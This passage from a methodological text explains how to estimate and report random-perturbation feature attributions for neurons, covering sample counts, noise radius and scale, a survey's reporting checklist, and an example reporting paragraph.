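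Recording the weighted sum as well as the activation also helps. In the example, the weighted sum has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the ReLU hides this. From the mean and standard deviation of 20 weighted sums, a researcher could typically place the activation probability between about 0.8% and 5%, assuming the sums are normally distributed. This rough estimate is enough to show that 20 copies are too few. The sums may not be normal for a neuron deep in a network, so the estimate is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

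The problem is less serious if the tolerance is absolute. Suppose the researcher needs the smoothed slope only to within 0.05, perhaps because other neurons have slopes near 1. The standard deviation of one reading is 0.149, so nine copies are enough, and an estimate of zero is off by only 0.023. Rare activation matters when the researcher cares about the size of a small response, or about the few inputs that cause it.

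A pilot also can't show that the radius is wrong. If the engineer had mistakenly added the noise after preprocessing, it would have been less than a quarter as strong as the camera's noise, but every standard error would have looked just as good.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item checklist for papers that use feature attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Several items apply directly to random perturbation:

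- the exact output under study, such as a class score before or after softmax
- what counts as a feature, and whether the displayed values are signed, absolute, clipped or rescaled
- the distribution of the perturbations
- the number of samples, the random seeds, the variance and, where feasible, evidence of convergence
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

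They also call for a sanity check, such as randomizing the network's weights and confirming that the explanation changes. This catches a map that only traces the edges in a photograph, which would look plausible at any σ and n.

The checklist can leave the radius ambiguous, as its own examples show. One, for a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 columns of data, reports an infidelity of 0.012 "at Gaussian noise σ = 0.1" without stating the units. If the columns are not standardized, noise of 0.1 is negligible for an income in dollars but large for a ratio of debt to income. Another example gives a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at r = 0.02 but omits the number of samples and the distance measure, both of which affect a sampled maximum.

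A study that relies on random perturbations should therefore give the target quantity as a formula, which also settles whether absolute values come before or after averaging. It should report the radius along with its scale, the number of coordinates, and the point at which the noise enters, and state whether the researcher clipped values to the valid range. It should also state whether the draws were independent, came in antithetic pairs, or were shared between neurons. In one extra line each, it should include the results at half and double the radius and the network's accuracy on the noisy copies, or the perplexity for a language model.

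For the camera example, most of this fits into a short paragraph:

"We measured E|a(x + σu) − a(x)| for one ReLU neuron and one 224 × 224-pixel photograph. We added independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, before preprocessing and without clipping. This σ is the camera's measured noise. Two runs of 275 independent copies, with seeds 1 and 2, gave 0.074 and 0.070. The combined estimate is 0.072, with a standard error of 0.002. The response was 0.039 at σ = 0.01 and 0.120 at σ = 0.04."
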